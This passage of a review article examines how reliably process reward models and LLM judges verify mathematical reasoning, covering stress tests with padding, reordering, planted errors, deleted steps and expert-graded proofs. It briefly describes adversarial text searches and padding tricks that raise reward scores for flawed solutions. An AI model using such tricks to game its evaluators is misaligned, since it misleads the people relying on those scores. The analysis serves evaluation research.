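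The same researchers also searched automatically for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. The search worked well on a 1.5B Skywork PRM but had little or no success on the two larger models.

### When wording and format do matter

Other studies complicate the finding that PRMs ignore wording. *CoLD* found that PRMs preferred steps lengthened by duplicating them or by having DeepSeek rewrite them more wordily. People checked 300 of the rewritten pairs and judged that 95.3% kept their meaning. Given eight original solutions and eight lengthened ones per question, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose the right answer on 45.0% of MATH problems. With a correction for length, this rose to 49.0%, and the solutions it chose were a little over half as long as before.

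*Reward Under Attack* found slightly lower scores for wordier text, so the two studies found effects in opposite directions. A preference too small to matter for a single score can still decide between two solutions that score almost the same. That would explain how length could affect a choice among 16 candidates, but not why the average changes have opposite signs. Scores also do not stay stable under rewording for every kind of text, since rewording clearly lowers the scores of solutions by a model trained to get high PRM scores.

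Format can matter much more than phrasing. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that compare two whole responses and are mostly trained on human preferences. In the mathematics part of a standard benchmark, the correct response always puts its answer in a box, while the wrong response puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered a leading model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model had partly learned which format goes with a correct answer, although 73% is still well above chance.

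Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of a reward model the researchers had trained by 4.9 points on reasoning tasks, while the other edits, some deliberately misleading, lowered it by an average of 21.9 points. Such models have a different purpose from PRMs, so the numbers don't carry over. But the results do show that a model can be stable under paraphrase and still be swayed by other superficial cues.

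### Padding a solution with restatements

EST-PRM, a set of stress tests that Shihab and colleagues published in June 2026, makes three kinds of edits to solutions, all meant to leave the final answer unchanged. The first adds steps that restate earlier ones. The second reorders steps that don't depend on each other, such as two separate calculations whose results are later added together. The third inserts expressions of confidence, such as "clearly" or "by definition".

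The researchers had Llama-3-70B write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from MATH, GSM8K and PRMBench, then corrupt half of the solutions with an error in the middle that led to a wrong answer. After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained. The researchers scored these with five PRM-style models and, for comparison, a Llama-3-8B judge that returns 1 or 0 for the whole solution.

Every PRM's score for a solution was the mean of its step scores, which makes the effect of padding easy to work out. Suppose the original k steps have an average score of r, and the m restatements have an average score of q. If the original steps keep their scores, then

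new score = (kr + mq) / (k + m)

Subtracting the old score, r, gives

change = m(q − r) / (k + m)

When a solution's score is the mean of its step scores, adding restatements raises it whenever they score higher on average than the original steps. For example, if four original steps average 0.60, adding four restatements that each score 0.90 would raise the mean to (4 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.90) / 8 = 0.75, a gain of 25% with no new reasoning. Adding just one would raise it to 0.66, a gain of 10%.

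The formula also implies that padding affects short solutions more, because each added step has more weight. Shihab and colleagues did find larger effects on GSM8K, where the solutions are shorter.

The problem here is averaging the step scores, which may themselves be reasonable. A faithful restatement of a true step is also true, so a good step verifier should give it a high score. If a solution's score were instead its lowest step score, adding high-scoring restatements could not raise it unless they also changed the scores of the original steps. The padding test therefore mainly tests the scoring rule and provides little evidence about whether a PRM can recognize a valid step.

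Padding could also lower a judge's score. On steps from PRM800K, *LUCID* found that GPT-5-mini approved verification steps about 12 percentage points less often than human labelers did, so it might give a solution a lower score for extra checking. However, those steps were already in the solutions, and nobody tested the effect of adding more.

### How edits weaken the link with correctness

An edit can also make scores less informative without raising them on average. Shihab and colleagues measure this by the correlation between a solution's score and its correctness. They model an edit as adding random noise to the scores. If the noise is unrelated to both the original scores and correctness, the covariance between score and correctness stays the same, but the scores become more spread out. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

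new correlation = old correlation × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_N²)

σ_S and σ_N are the standard deviations of the original scores and the noise, respectively. If they are equal, the correlation falls by a factor of √2. For Math-Shepherd's PRM, it would fall from 0.381 to 0.269.

The table shows each model's original correlation, how much that correlation fell under each edit, and the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% after padding or reordering.

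| Model | Original correlation | Loss, padding | Loss, reordering | Loss, confidence words | Scores raised by padding | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
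| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3-8B judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 | – | – |

Padding hurt the Qwen and DeepSeek models most, while reordering hurt Math-Shepherd and Skywork most. Confidence words caused a drop of no more than 0.020 in any model, about the same as neutral filler text caused in Math-Shepherd, but they raised 13.9% of the Qwen PRM's scores by more than 10%.

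The original correlations are low. The highest is 0.434, so the scores account for less than a fifth of the variation in correctness at best. Many of the wrong solutions had a deliberate error in the middle, which a step verifier should find. Averaging the step scores is probably part of the reason, because one low score barely changes the mean score of a long solution.

The RLHFlow result is another reason to suspect the averaging of step scores. Its correlation of 0.100 suggests that the model's scores carry almost no useful signal, and it left little room for any edit to lower it. But Xu and colleagues used only the last step's score and raised best-of-8 accuracy from 24.8% to 33.0% with what appears to be the same PRM.

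This study counts a solution as correct whenever its final answer matches the reference. As in best-of-N tests, a PRM is therefore marked down for catching an invalid step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

Reordering can also break a solution, which makes it a weaker test. Three annotators examined 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid, compared with 3.6% of the padded solutions and 1.1% of those with confidence words. The researchers removed the invalid cases they found but checked only this sample by hand, so other broken solutions probably remain in the data, and some of them deserve lower scores. These broken solutions can't explain why the models differ so much, because all the models scored the same kinds of edits, and the Llama judge lost only 0.014 from reordering.

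The noise formula doesn't describe the reordering results well either. For noise to cause the 0.152 drop for Math-Shepherd's PRM, the noise's standard deviation would have to be a third larger than that of the original scores. The plotted scores suggest a different cause, because after reordering, the scores of wrong solutions tended to rise while those of right solutions mostly didn't change. The formula assumes that score changes are unrelated to correctness, yet Shihab and colleagues present this pattern as exactly what it predicts. A change that favors wrong solutions is a more serious problem than random noise, because averaging over more examples won't remove it.

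Shihab and colleagues also tried three ways to detect the edits, using Math-Shepherd's PRM.

| Method | Padded solutions flagged | Reordered solutions flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lower of the PRM's and an LLM judge's scores | 19% | 34% | 5–6% |
| Subtract a penalty for each step | 13% | 22% | 4–5% |
| Reject scores outside the normal range | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The last method failed because the edited solutions' scores stayed within the normal range. The first two methods had low detection rates, and they also require the original solution, because they flag a solution when its score is more than 10% higher than the original's. Someone who receives an edited solution won't normally have the original.

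### What the reactions suggest about the scores

If PRMs check whether the solution is consistent with the question, that would explain several of these results. Scores would change a lot when the question and the solution contain different numbers, as they did for all three PRMs tested with that edit. They would change less with an unrelated question, which may contain nothing that contradicts the solution, and hardly at all with a faithful paraphrase. Small language models do something similar when they check a sum by comparing two digits without redoing the addition.

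The models have different weaknesses, so this can't be the whole explanation. The Qwen PRM usually caught false assumptions that the Skywork PRM missed, and the order of the steps affected Math-Shepherd's scores much more than the Qwen PRM's. These differences probably reflect training labels and scoring rules as well as ability. Results for one PRM are therefore a poor guide to another. Nearly all the models tested here are open PRMs with 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly from 2024 and early 2025.

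A model that verified every step would also score paraphrased solutions the same and lower its scores when numbers were changed, so neither result is evidence against verification. The high scores for solutions to the wrong question are stronger evidence against it, but they could come from a model that checks whether the steps follow from one another without checking them against the question. To distinguish that kind of checking from a search for contradictions, a test needs an invalid step that contradicts nothing around it.

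## Do judges notice a broken or missing step in an otherwise good solution?

A judge can sometimes catch an invalid step just by noticing that a later line contradicts it. C2-Faith, a benchmark from March 2026, prevents this in one task by hiding everything after the suspect step. Other solutions in the benchmark have steps deleted to test whether the judge notices the omission.

### Altering one step

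Mittal and Arike built C2-Faith from 450 PRM800K solutions in which human labelers had marked every step as positive. The median solution had 13 steps. In each solution, they had a language model rewrite one step between 30% and 90% of the way through. They told the model to keep the tone and style natural but break the logic, for example by flipping an inequality, swapping two quantities or applying the wrong rule. In one case, the model changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but the wrong calculation for that solution.

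Three judges from 2025 read each solution up to and including the altered step and decided whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In a second run they saw the original step instead, and the false alarm rate is how often they rejected it. The table shows percentages, with balanced F1 calculated from the first two columns.

| Judge | Altered steps caught | Sound steps flagged | Difference | Balanced F1 |
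|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 71.3 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 65.1 | 80.8 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 81.6 | 90.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors, but it also flagged almost three in ten sound steps. Subtracting each judge's false alarm rate from its detection rate moves DeepSeek-V3.1 from first place to last. The detection rate alone favors judges that flag many steps, since a judge that flagged everything would catch every error. The difference removes this advantage, because a judge that flags steps at random flags altered and sound steps at the same rate and scores 0. A perfect judge scores 1. The difference equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

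False alarms matter even more in ordinary use, because most steps in a typical solution are sound. If the rates in the table held for every step of a 13-step solution with one error, DeepSeek-V3.1 would flag an average of about 3.6 of the 12 sound steps, and o4-mini about 1.2.

In the next task, the judges read the whole solution and named the first step that didn't follow, or returned −1 if every step followed.

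| Judge | Named the altered step | Flagged any step in the altered solution | Flagged any step in the intact solution | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.6 | 89.3 | 54.9 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 | 88.4 | 49.3 | 39.1 |
| o4-mini | 68.0 | 94.2 | 40.4 | 53.8 |

Mittal and Arike conclude that locating an error is much harder than detecting one. But false alarms alone could account for most of the gap. A judge that names the first faulty step it finds will name the wrong one if it raises a false alarm before it reaches the altered step. The altered steps were about 56% of the way through on average. If a judge flags a share F of intact solutions and its false alarms are spread evenly, the chance of a false alarm before that point is roughly

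1 − (1 − F)^0.56

This gives 36% for GPT-4.1, 32% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for o4-mini. The judges flagged a solution but named the wrong step in 32%, 33% and 26% of cases, respectively. The steps they named were also 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early on average, as this explanation predicts. Their main weakness in this task may therefore be that they tend to object to sound steps.

The prompts may have caused some of those objections. The printed prompts for both tasks include the solution's steps but not the question. A sound step that is the first to use a number from the question would therefore seem unsupported, and the single-step prompt requires all the necessary information to be in the earlier steps.

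Some of the misses may be reasonable too, because a few of the rewritten steps may still have followed logically. Mittal and Arike cite the fact that all three judges caught 79.8% of the edits as evidence that the edits are real logical flaws, but that doesn't establish that the other fifth were flawed.

With these reservations, the single-step results are fairly good evidence that the judges can assess an inference, but they don't fully separate checking validity from checking consistency. If an earlier line mentions 5!, a judge could catch "4! = 24" by comparing the two numbers, without working out which one belongs in the solution. In the whole-solution task, the later steps also continue from the original step, so they often contradict the altered one.

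### What the judges wrote when they missed an error

Mittal and Arike examined the explanations o4-mini gave with its verdicts. When it caught an altered step, it typically wrote that the step "does not follow" or contradicted earlier steps. When it missed one, it used phrases such as "directly follows" and "a valid next step". Mittal and Arike suggest that the judge accepted the steps it missed because they were plausible, without verifying them rigorously.

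The wording of o4-mini's explanations is only weak evidence that it didn't check the steps, because a judge that checked a step and made a mistake would also write that the step follows. It would be more useful to compare its explanations for altered steps it wrongly passed with those for sound steps it rightly passed. If both sets were equally brief and general, the judge might be treating both kinds of step the same way.

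The judge, o4-mini, seems to do better when a step contains something to calculate or compare. Mathematical symbols were denser in the steps it caught (0.235) than in those it missed (0.139), while words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were more common in the missed steps. It caught 93% to 95% of edits that swapped a single number or operator but only 81% of moderate rewrites, which changed more of the wording. These differences are uncertain because o4-mini missed only about 36 steps in total and only 37 of the 450 edits were moderate rewrites.

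The judges often missed different steps, and Mittal and Arike estimate that combining them could raise detection above 98%. But if one judge's objection were enough to reject a step, the combination would also include every judge's false alarms.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

A correct final answer might make a judge less likely to look for a bad step. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions from general reasoning, medical and financial benchmarks, and wrote an explanation that was deliberately right, wrong or incomplete but presented as normal. In a new prompt, the same model then saw the question and its own response, and answered yes or no to whether a description fit that response. For a right answer with a wrong explanation, the description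 was that the answer was correct but the reasoning was "incorrect or misleading".

| What the model wrote | How often it later said yes | Score corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right explanation | 83% | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | 79% | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong explanation | 90% | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete explanation | 46% | −0.08 |

The corrected score is (p − 0.5) / 0.5, where p is the share of yes verdicts, so coin tosses would score 0 on average.

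The models usually identified a wrong explanation even when the answer was right. They did better when the answer was also wrong, but that case is easier because a model that can produce the right answer can detect a mistake without checking the explanation. Process reward models did worse on a related task with harder material, where several located fewer than a third of the errors in Olympiad-level solutions with right answers.

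The results varied widely between models. GPT-4o recognized all of its wrong explanations, while GPT-5 recognized only 47%. Answering yes counts as success in every row, so a model that tends to agree will score well, and GPT-5 isn't necessarily the worse judge. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from consistent judgment. The method also doesn't independently check that the explanations were wrong. If a model tried to write a wrong explanation but wrote a sound one, answering no later would be correct but would count as a failure.

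Two other papers separate the answer from the steps when grading mathematics. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes Olympiad solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and prompts its judge to return "wrong" for any error in calculation or logic. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses five judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of step error. Their verdicts agreed closely with human labels on the development set (overall F1 of 0.93). This result shows that judges can find faulty steps behind right answers, at least on inequality problems, when their prompts direct them to particular kinds of error.

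On incomplete explanations, however, the ten models did no better than chance. This may be partly because incompleteness is hard to define. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's example, the task is to pick the prime number from 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the response chooses 11 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. They call this incomplete because it doesn't rule out other divisors such as 5. But every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, so the check is enough. The response also eliminates the other three options, so a judge could reasonably call the explanation complete.

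### Deleting steps

The other half of C2-Faith tests completeness. Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle of the same 450 solutions. In a 13-step solution, this removes between one and six steps and leaves the beginning and end in place. The judges, who saw the question this time, scored how much of the necessary reasoning was present. A score of 4 means all of it was present, 3 means most of it was, and 2 means several important steps were missing.

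GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores, using the same rubric but with access to the original solution and a list of the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges lowered their scores when more steps were deleted, but not by enough. Their scores fell by 0.61 to 0.87 points between the lightest and heaviest deletions, while the reference score fell by 1.30. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the judges still gave an average score of about 3, which is defined as most of the reasoning being present. At that level, they were also poor at identifying which solutions had lost the most. The rank correlation between their scores and the reference was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and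 o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

GPT-4.1 scored the most heavily cut solutions 2.95 when it was given only the remaining steps and 2.17 when it was also given the removed ones. The drop of almost 0.8 points suggests that it had missed many of the deletions when it was given only the remaining steps. But a list of removed steps can also encourage a lower score, whether or not the steps mattered. No human scores are available to show which of the two scores is more accurate.

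Mittal and Arike attribute these scores to judges treating surface coherence as evidence of completeness. This is plausible because the remaining steps are still fluent and in the right order. But a judge that works out the missing steps itself and doesn't penalize the solution for skipping them could give the same scores.

### Why a missing step is different from an invalid one

An evaluator can check a stated inference against what came before it. When a step is missing, the evaluator has to work out which step the argument requires and then notice that it isn't there.

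A missing step also needn't make anything invalid. Let Γ stand for the question and the earlier steps, s for the deleted step and φ for the step after it, and let ⊢ mean "entails". If the original solution was sound, then Γ ⊢ s, and Γ together with s entails φ. It follows that

Γ ⊢ φ

The next step therefore still follows without s, but it requires a larger inference. For example, someone might delete the line that divides the numerator and denominator by 16 when simplifying 16/64 = 1/4. The equation remains valid, and most readers would supply the division without noticing. Under the definition of step validity, a verifier should accept the remaining solution.

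Most deletions in C2-Faith leave the argument intact, because the deleted steps were themselves correct. A deletion does break the argument when the step introduced something new. For example, deleting "let x be the number of apples" would leave x undefined in the following lines. A low completeness score can be right in either case.

Judges can fill in a missing rule as well as a missing deduction. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 900 logic puzzles and asked models to prove a conclusion from each puzzle's numbered facts and rules. Each step of a proof lists the facts and rules it uses. To grade a proof, a language model translates the steps into formal logic, and the automatic theorem prover Prover9 checks whether the listed premises entail each step.

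In one proof by QwQ-32B, a step concludes that something is controlled because a system is operational and has dispensers. The puzzle contains a rule that connects these facts:

operational and dispensers → controlled

The step doesn't cite the rule needed to derive the conclusion from the two facts. Prover9 rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues conclude that judges favor plausible meaning over strict entailment and fill in missing rules themselves.

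That reading is reasonable, but the mistake is less serious than it sounds because the puzzle states the missing rule. The conclusion does follow from the question and the earlier steps, but the list of premises leaves out the rule. A judge that passes the step is right that the conclusion holds but wrong that the proof, as written, establishes it.

A second case shows that judges can be too strict about a compressed inference as well as too lenient about an incomplete one. A model concluded "not C" in one step from "A or B", "A implies not C" and "B implies not C". The step is valid, but the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rejected it. When the judge model only translated the step and Prover9 checked it, the step passed.

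These are single cases, and *LogicGraph* doesn't report how often judges make either mistake, only their overall agreement with human annotators, who were four of the paper's authors. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the annotators on 77.3% of steps when it judged them with a reference proof. When it translated the steps for Prover9 instead, without a reference proof, agreement was 98.8%. As judges, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in thinking mode agreed on 86.1% and 87.2%. Translating steps for Prover9 suits puzzles whose steps cite numbered premises, but steps in ordinary mathematical solutions rarely do.

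### Are omissions harder to notice than additions?

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) directly compares how judges respond to omissions and additions. Four small open judges read worked solutions and decided whether the answer followed. The solutions were either intact, missing a required calculation, or supplemented with an invented supporting fact. The table shows the percentage of each type that each judge rejected.

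| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0 | 4.7 | 29.3 |

The judges passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The three smaller models passed solutions with invented facts just as often, so their results are little evidence of a specific problem with omissions. Qwen2.5-3B returned "VALID" for 148 of 150 items. Only the largest judge treated the two kinds of flaw differently. It flagged solutions with invented facts 27.3 percentage points more often than correct solutions, but flagged those with a deleted step only 2.7 points more often.

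Madiraju accepts that a judge can defensibly pass a solution with a deleted step when a reader can infer the step, since the prompt asked only whether the answer followed. Another of his experiments suggests that many gaps are easy to fill. Gemma-4-E2B had to continue a chain of reasoning with one intermediate value deleted. It reached the right answer in 42% of cases when the gap came early, 78% when it came in the middle and 98% when it came late. Wrong values in the same places did this model much more harm. It reached the right answer in 19%, 23% and 35% of cases, and it pointed out the wrong value 34% of the time.

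Models also have trouble with omissions that take no reasoning to find. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, such as lines of a poem or code change. The models had to list what was missing. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%. Three of the models also had to find lines inserted into poems and code changes. They scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes, and on average did 56.9% worse with omissions.

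Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the models' attention mechanism, which matches against text that is present and so has nothing to match at a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the placeholders also show the models where to look.

More recent judges show the same asymmetry on clinical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarizing it. They compared the score of each flawed note with the score of a correct note that was otherwise identical. Eight judge designs based on one GPT-family model scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Chance is 50%, and ties count as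 half. Two of the designs showed a similar gap with a Gemini-family model as the judge.

A fact missing from a clinical note usually can't be inferred from the rest, so the judges can't have passed these notes because a reader could fill the gap. That makes the result better evidence that judges fail to notice omissions than a test with a deleted line of algebra would be. It may not apply to reasoning, though, where a judge can try to derive the missing step. Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment by Biro's team in which physicians caught omissions about as often as errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This suggests that people, unlike the judges, don't miss omissions more often than errors, although the physicians were reviewing messages to patients, not clinical notes.

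### When a gap should count against a solution

An LLM judge can also identify a gap and still accept the answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusions but didn't name the deciding provision, a good-faith exception. Three LLM judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, mentioned the omission but still classified the answer's reasoning as acceptable. One human examiner criticized the omission, while the other considered the provision implicit.

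That is only one answer, but it shows why a high pass rate for incomplete solutions is hard to interpret without a stated standard. Some grading prompts now include one. The prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) separates critical errors, which break the logical chain, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be correct but the argument is incomplete. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) is stricter, counting a gap as a critical error only if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods.

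By that test, many of the deletions in C2-Faith would probably not be critical errors, since they come from school competition problems with small steps that a competent reader could fill in. The uncited rule in *LogicGraph* would not be one either, because a reader can find it in the puzzle. Harder proofs contain gaps that a reader can't fill. For example, a judge tested by Pandit and colleagues accepted a general claim that the proof had established for only one input.

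## Can judges find the errors in proofs by strong models?

The judge Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted this claim in a proof by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The proof showed that two polynomials were equal at one point, then treated them as equal everywhere and matched their coefficients. That doesn't follow, since x² and x are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. Seed-OSS-36B passed the step without mentioning the error.

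That error arose naturally, and natural errors in hard proofs are probably harder to catch than planted ones. A planted error usually replaces one line of a sound solution, so later lines may contradict it. A model usually builds on its own mistake, so the later lines agree with it. Many proof problems also have no final answer, so a judge can't solve the problem and compare answers. Pandit and colleagues estimate that 10.3% of ProcessBench is open-ended in this way, compared with 78.5% of Hard2Verify, their own benchmark from October 2025.

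### The Hard2Verify results

Hard2Verify has 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of these solutions. A team of 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labeled all 1,860 steps. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed.

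The annotators marked 780 steps, or 42%, as wrong. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no wrong step.

The 29 evaluators were 23 LLM judges and six PRMs. They labeled every step without a reference solution, and in a separate task they named the first wrong step. The table shows percentages for eight of the evaluators.

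| Evaluator | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | Balanced F1, all steps | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
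| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

All eight judges pass most of the correct steps, and they differ mainly in how many wrong ones they catch. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B pass nearly every step. A judge that responded only to coherence would do the same, because these proofs read well even where they are wrong. But a judge that tried to check each step and passed whatever it couldn't refute would too.

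GPT-5's results are harder to explain by surface coherence alone. It flagged at least one step in 94% of the flawed solutions and accepted every step in 86% of the flawless ones. When asked to locate the first error, it did so correctly in 63% of the flawed solutions.

Models that scored high on ProcessBench did much worse at finding the first error here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5. Leniency alone does not explain the PRM's low score, since it flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions and in 44% of the flawless ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 100 solutions, only 18 of them flawless, which would make them less precise than the judges' results.

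The wording of the task also mattered. When judges labeled every step and the researchers took the first "no" as the answer, GPT-5's score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labeling each step makes a judge inspect it more closely. But Seed-OSS-36B's score fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

### Steps that rest on an earlier mistake

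Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier error. This lowers the score of an evaluator that checks each inference locally, possibly by a lot. The 158 flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps, of which 158 are first errors and 622 come later. Some of the later steps contain new mistakes, and others only inherit an old one. If all 622 were inherited, an evaluator that found every first error but judged later steps only on whether they followed would flag 20% of the wrong steps, close to the 22% that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged.

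The PRM's step-level score is therefore weak evidence that it can't recognize an invalid inference. The prompt explained the rule to the LLM judges, but there is no way to explain it to a PRM that only returns scores. But finding the first error doesn't depend on the rule, and the PRM located it in only 28% of the flawed solutions and GPT-4.1 in 12%. The rule may exaggerate these evaluators' weakness, but it doesn't fully explain it.

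### Thinking longer and judging repeatedly

Judges did considerably better when they reasoned more before giving a verdict. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, balanced F1 on steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 improved by about 12% in relative terms.

Pandit and colleagues found that voting over short judgments barely changed the score. They sampled up to 16 verdicts from gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting and took the majority label for each step. They argue that checking a proof is sequential work, so a judge gains more from spending longer on each step than from making many quick attempts.

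The arithmetic of voting offers another explanation. Suppose a judge has a 30% chance of catching a particular error each time it reads the proof, and the readings are independent. Over nine readings, the chance that a majority catches the error is only 10%. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁹ ≈ 96%

A majority vote over repeated readings makes a judge more reliable only on errors that it already catches more than half the time. Flagging a step after a single objection catches many more errors but also raises more false alarms. If the judge wrongly objects to a sound step 5% of the time, nine readings produce at least one objection to 37% of sound steps.

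In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the stricter rule on Hard2Verify. GPT-5.4 mini judged each solution eight times, and a step counted as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, more than GPT-5 caught in a single run, but it also raised more false alarms. GPT-5.4 mini is newer than GPT-5, so the rule may not explain all of the improvement.

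Longer reasoning doesn't always produce more accurate verdicts. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that longer reasoning made all their judges more consistent across three runs on the same proof, but the most accurate judge on average was Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting.

### What newer judges miss

Naik and colleagues tested six models as judges on three sets of competition proofs that human experts had graded. The models had to decide whether each proof was correct without seeing a reference solution. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

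The open models accepted incorrect proofs more often than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but rejected correct proofs at nearly the same rate. The prompt could matter more than the model. A strict step-by-step prompt made every judge reject more correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%.

The written verdicts show two ways a judge can miss an error. In one case, gpt-oss-120B repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In another, it invented the justification that the proof lacked and did not report the gap. Naik and colleagues found both failures in all the models they examined. The second failure resembles how judges fill in missing rules in logic puzzles, but here the missing argument was a core part of the proof.

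Smaller models are often able to find these errors but don't do so reliably. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model found the error in 137 of them with at least one of 12 prompts, and in 108 with the strictest single prompt. These figures are probably optimistic, because the agent tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs. Also, GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of them. With some prompts, the model wrongly flagged many correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them.

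*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tests judges on harder mathematics, using 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models. Experts labeled each proof as valid or invalid and explained any errors. They separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix.

Each judge also had to explain its verdict, and another model compared the explanation with the experts' analysis. That model agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The table gives percentages.

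| Judge | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 |

For about a quarter of the proofs GPT-5.5 correctly rejected, its explanation did not match the experts' analysis. Some of these explanations may have been incomplete, but others cited the wrong fault. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would count all of these rejections as successful checks, so even high verdict accuracy does not reliably show that a judge verifies reasoning.

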